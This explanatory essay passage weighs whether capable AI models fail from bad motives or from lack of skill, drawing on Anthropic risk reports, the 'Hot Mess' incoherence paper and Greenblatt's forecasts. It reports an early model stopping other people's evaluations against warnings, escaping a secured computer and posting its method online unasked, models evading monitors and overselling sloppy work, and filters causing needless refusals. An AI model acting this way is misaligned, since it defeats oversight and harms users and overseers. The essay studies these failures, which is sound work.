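Anthropic explains this with an analogy to mountaineering guides. A seasoned guide is more careful than a novice, but clients hire the seasoned guide for harder climbs and follow them to more dangerous places. Suppose the novice leads only easy climbs and has an accident on 2% of them, and 1% of those accidents kill the client. The seasoned guide has an accident on only 0.5% of climbs, but 10% of those accidents are fatal. A client's risk of death is then 0.02% per climb with the novice and 0.05% with the seasoned guide.

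A more capable model can do more harm when it acts on a bad motive. It also tends to choose methods that an ordinary user finds hard to follow, and people are tempted to supervise it less because it is useful. In the cost comparison, both the harm per failure and the time until someone notices therefore increase.

In one incident, a researcher asked an early version of the model to stop a single evaluation that was no longer producing useful results. It stopped all the similar evaluations on the server, including other people's, despite specific warnings to be careful. In another incident, a simulated user told the model to try to escape a secured computer and message a researcher. It did both, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked.

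Anthropic did not know how risky these early versions were when it first let its staff use them. Its automated tests could not easily reproduce the long sessions on networked computers in which such incidents happen. On every test that isolated the model's dispositions, even the early versions looked safer than Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic therefore attributes the added risk to the model's abilities and the new uses they allow, rather than to worse motives.

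This is good evidence that missing a bad motive can become more harmful even as motives improve, but weaker evidence about which error does more harm. Anthropic's warning about greater harm covers "dangerous misunderstandings" of requests as well as bad motives, and a misunderstanding may be a skill problem. The loss of the evaluations that went down would have been the same if the model had merely misread the request. Anthropic's separate risk assessment for the model, which rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models," leaves out honest mistakes, so it can't be used to compare the two errors.

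Later releases have not followed a simple pattern. Claude Mythos 5, released in June, did slightly worse than Mythos Preview on Anthropic's behavior tests. Its risk rating stayed at "very low," after Anthropic corrected a summary that had said "low." The smaller Claude Sonnet 5 was also rated "very low," though Anthropic judged it riskier than earlier Sonnet models. Anthropic found no new concerning alignment properties in July's Claude Opus 5, which was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5.

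In August, Anthropic raised its broad estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low." Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company also did not plan to release an internal model that was apparently more powerful than Mythos. But the higher rating may reflect Anthropic's confidence more than any change in its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic cited recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations and added that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low."

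The next model, Claude Mythos 5.1, kept the "low" rating in September. Anthropic found its behavior slightly worse overall than Opus 5's but better than Mythos 5's. So greater capability has not reliably made behavior worse or better. The ratings have gradually risen, but they are a developer's judgments of its own products, and words like "low" and "very low" are too vague to use in a cost formula.

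### Do stronger models fail by accident?

Capable models might instead fail mostly by losing track of long, complicated tasks. In that case q would fall as capability rises, and developers would have more reason to assume a lack of skill. The main experimental support for this view comes from *The Hot Mess of AI*. Its researchers gave models the same questions over and over, usually at least 30 times each, and split the errors into two parts:

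Error = bias² + variance

Incoherence = variance / error

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ between attempts. The researchers defined incoherence as the total variance across a set of questions divided by the total error. A model that always picks the same wrong option has an incoherence of 0, and a model whose errors are entirely inconsistent has an incoherence of 1.

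Here is an invented example:

| | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 25% |
| Larger model | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 60% |

The larger model has less of both kinds of error, but its incoherence is higher because its bias fell faster than its variance.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family in the summer of 2025, and these models are now old. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, real software bugs, and questions from safety tests. On every task, errors became less consistent as the models reasoned longer or took more actions.

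Harder questions usually take longer, so the researchers also compared different attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than the median were considerably less consistent than the shorter ones, but about as accurate.

The results for model size were mixed. On easy general-knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, their errors were less consistent, but that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance, meaning they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

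The LessWrong user RobertM objects, in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, that this measure has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question counts as perfectly coherent, while a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 counts as extremely incoherent. RobertM sees no reason to think the second model won't coherently pursue goals that conflict with people's interests.

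RobertM also points out that the small models in the optimization experiment made large systematic errors because they lacked ability. A systematic error therefore needn't come from a bad motive.

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's researchers, agreed that parts of the accompanying blog post were sloppy and took the blame. He revised it to clarify that incoherence describes only the makeup of a model's errors, not how many it makes. But he defended the paper. He thinks a model whose errors come almost entirely from variance would be safer, because an unintended goal would be unlikely to persist from one run to the next. He makes an exception for bad goals that training directly rewarded.

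Another critic questioned the comparison between attempts at the same question. A short argument might plausibly support only two of the four options, while a long one could be made to support any of them. Answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of how the questions work, and the result would be weak evidence about the models.

People and machines make more careless mistakes on harder tasks, so variance should rise with difficulty whatever the model's motives are. If bias² stays at 0.05 while variance rises from 0.05 to 0.20, incoherence rises from 50% to 80%.

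Sohl-Dickstein considers the link between task length and incoherence extremely robust, and the critics mostly accept that it exists but dispute what it means. The revised post for *The Hot Mess of AI* describes an "inconsistent relationship" between intelligence and incoherence. The evidence therefore supports expecting more erratic failures on longer tasks, but not a general rule that smarter models fail more by accident. The erratic failures may also need different remedies, since *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that they have at least three causes.

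### What the accident evidence leaves out

The most important limit of the study is one that its researchers identify themselves. They divide bias into two parts:

Bias = bias from missing the training goal + bias in the training goal itself

The second part arises when training rewards something other than what the developer wants. The researchers believe their tasks had little of it, because each had a clear target, such as the correct option or a set of software tests to pass. They worry that when the goal is badly chosen, this part would account for most errors as models improve, because more capable models make fewer errors of other kinds.

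A proxy reward that favors complete-looking memos is a badly chosen goal of this kind. The study is therefore some evidence against models developing stable goals they weren't trained to have. It provides much less evidence about the motive problems that training rewards, and its researchers conclude that reward hacking deserves relatively more attention.

Even where incoherence rises, the remaining systematic errors can do more harm in total if people give the more capable model more tasks. Suppose, to simplify, that the bias² and variance figures for the two invented models were rates of failure per task. The smaller model would make 300 systematic errors in 1,000 tasks. The larger model would make 400 in 10,000 tasks, even though systematic errors would be only 40% of its failures, compared with 75% of the smaller model's.

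Systematic errors also add up when random ones may not. Suppose an assistant estimates the value of 10,000 legal claims. Its random errors are typically $5,000 in either direction, and it also values every claim $100 too low. Almost all of its error is variance, so its incoherence is 99.96%. But the random errors largely cancel out, leaving a typical total of about $500,000, while the small bias adds up to $1 million. A company that pays all the claims would gain mainly from the bias. For an individual claimant, random error would still be the greater risk, and some accidents, such as deleting files, never cancel out.

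Developers can also remove variance more easily than bias. Averaging several of o4-mini's answers to each science question reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers but didn't change bias. For the larger invented model, averaging ten answers would cut variance from 0.06 to 0.006 and incoherence from 60% to 13%, so most of the remaining error would be systematic. This works for questions, but an agent usually can't take an action ten times and average the results.

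### When a test stops being useful

Bad motives do more harm in a more capable model. That would matter less if developers could still find them reliably, but a stronger model may be better at hiding them, whether or not it does so on purpose.

In the original law firm example, there was a 20% chance that motive had caused the omissions. The developer had a test that caught 60% of motive problems and raised a false alarm for 10% of skill problems. This is how the value of the test changes as it catches fewer:

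| Motive problems caught | Chance of motive after a negative result | Expected cost saved by testing |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 4.8 |
| 50% | 12% | 2.4 |
| 40% | 14% | 0 |
| 30% | 16% | 0 |

Once the test catches 40% or less, a negative result no longer brings the chance of motive below the 14% threshold, so the developer might as well skip the test.

Higher stakes can have the same effect even if the model doesn't get better at hiding its motives. If each misleading memo did twice as much harm, a missed motive would cost 240 and the threshold would fall to 8%. The test that catches 60% of motive problems would leave a 10% chance of motive after a negative result, which is above that threshold. A test would have to catch more than 70% to be worth running. So developers may need better tests as they give their models higher-stakes work.

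There are some signs that testing is getting harder. According to figures cheema quotes, Anthropic linked awareness of being tested to concrete choices more often in Mythos 5.2 than in Claude Opus 5 or Opus 5.5. Mythos 5.1 was among the best models Anthropic had tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing secret side tasks undetected. Anthropic calls this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Anthropic's monitoring found no case of the model deliberately underperforming, but that is less reassuring because the model may be good at avoiding detection.

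A developer can also learn less from experience with older models when a new model is much more capable. Anthropic has argued that if its earlier models had coherently pursued dangerous goals, it would have seen warning signs after releasing them. It gave this argument less weight for Mythos Preview because the jump in ability from Opus 4.6 was larger than earlier jumps. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that abilities and dispositions "might change suddenly with scale" as a limitation of its assessment. Pan and colleagues saw such sudden changes in their traffic simulation.

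Tests can improve too. Anthropic reports that both its monitoring and its alignment assessment improved between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and stronger models can help developers look for bad motives in other models. The share of motive problems that tests catch could rise or fall, depending on whether the tests or the models improve faster, and nobody has measured that directly.

When a test stops helping, that alone doesn't justify applying the motive remedy as harshly as possible. In the example, skill is still the cause four times out of five, so a developer who applies the motive remedy will usually be training honesty into an assistant that needed more knowledge. A mild penalty for wrong answers and a legal database would together address both possible causes. The developer has to choose between them only if it can't do both.

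### Harder work brings ignorance back

The argument for worrying less about skill as models become more capable is that their knowledge gaps shrink. A model that knows more law has fewer gaps to fill with invented precedents. Honesty training should also make it withhold fewer correct answers, because its chance of being right will be above the threshold for answering on more questions.

People respond to better models by giving them harder work. Suppose an assistant used by lawyers is right on 95% of routine questions and 60% of difficult ones. If four-fifths of the questions are routine, it is right 88% of the time overall. A better version gets 99% of the routine questions and 75% of the difficult ones right, but lawyers now trust it enough that four-fifths of their questions are difficult. Its overall accuracy falls to about 80%, even though it is better at both kinds of question. If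 the penalty for wrong answers makes answering worthwhile only when the assistant is more than 90% likely to be right, it would still have to decline every difficult question, and these are now most of its work.

New models take on work that nobody would have given their predecessors. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes software migrations that its engineers could not otherwise have completed, and two solved problems in black hole physics. In work at that level, the mistakes a model makes out of ignorance are harder to recognize than a made-up court case.

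Greater knowledge doesn't guarantee better judgment about when to answer. Asked factual questions without access to outside sources, Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower, though the difference was within the margin of error. A developer might suspect from the extra wrong answers alone that the newer model had become more willing to bluff, or conclude from the extra right answers alone that it knew more.

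Greater capability can also require caution for reasons unrelated to the model's honesty. Because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking, Anthropic gave its misuse filters a wider safety margin and accepts that they will block some harmless requests. They block fewer of these than Fable 5's filters did at launch, but they are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's, so users of the more capable model can face more needless refusals in this area.

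In Anthropic's adversarial tests, Mythos Preview cooperated with attempted misuse less than half as often as Opus 4.6, without refusing harmless requests more often. If a model can distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones, a developer can make it stricter without making it much less useful. The loss from over-caution therefore depends on whether the model's judgment improves as fast as the questions get harder.

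### Poor work that looks good

In April, Greenblatt forecast that the misbehavior he saw would probably become much less of a problem within a year, with a 45% chance that it would almost disappear. He was more confident that models would stop quitting early than that they would stop overselling their work.

In Redwood Research's post, Greenblatt applies this forecast to tasks that will be about as hard for future models as his tasks are for current ones, and about as hard to check, so he isn't just predicting that today's tasks will become easy. If he is right, better models could bring real improvement even at the edge of their ability.

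The motive problems that remain could still be harder to find. Suppose a model has 20 motive problems, of which 15 take a month to notice and 5 take a year. The developer fixes 14 of the easy ones and 1 of the hard ones. A quarter of the problems are left, but the average time to notice one has risen from under 4 months to almost 10. Greenblatt expects commercial pressure to have roughly this effect.

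At the start of 2025, he thought AI might be heading for a future he calls "Hackistan," where models cheat often and increasingly cleverly but people can usually detect it afterwards. He now thinks "Slopolis," his scenario in which capable models do sloppy work that looks good, is more likely around the time AI can fully automate AI research. Current models do much of their reasoning in readable text, which he thinks makes scheming and well-hidden cheating less likely. He expects that this may change, and if it does, he will worry more about models with secret long-term goals.

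Since Slopolis could come from a problem of motive or of skill, more capability might not cure it. How companies improve their models would also matter. If they collect better training data for commercial tasks that are fairly easy to check, their models could become excellent at those tasks without getting much better at safety research. Greenblatt is more hopeful about methods that teach good habits on some tasks that carry over to others. He thinks these methods could mostly solve the problem if the models aren't scheming, but by default would do little against scheming.

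A developer could look for the cause by adapting the earlier test of whether an assistant invents fewer cases when it expects a clerk to check them. The developer would give the model research questions that seem open but whose answers are already known to the developer, and lead it to expect careful checking on only half of them. But this test requires problems that somebody has already solved, and Greenblatt worries most about research that people can't yet do or reliably judge.
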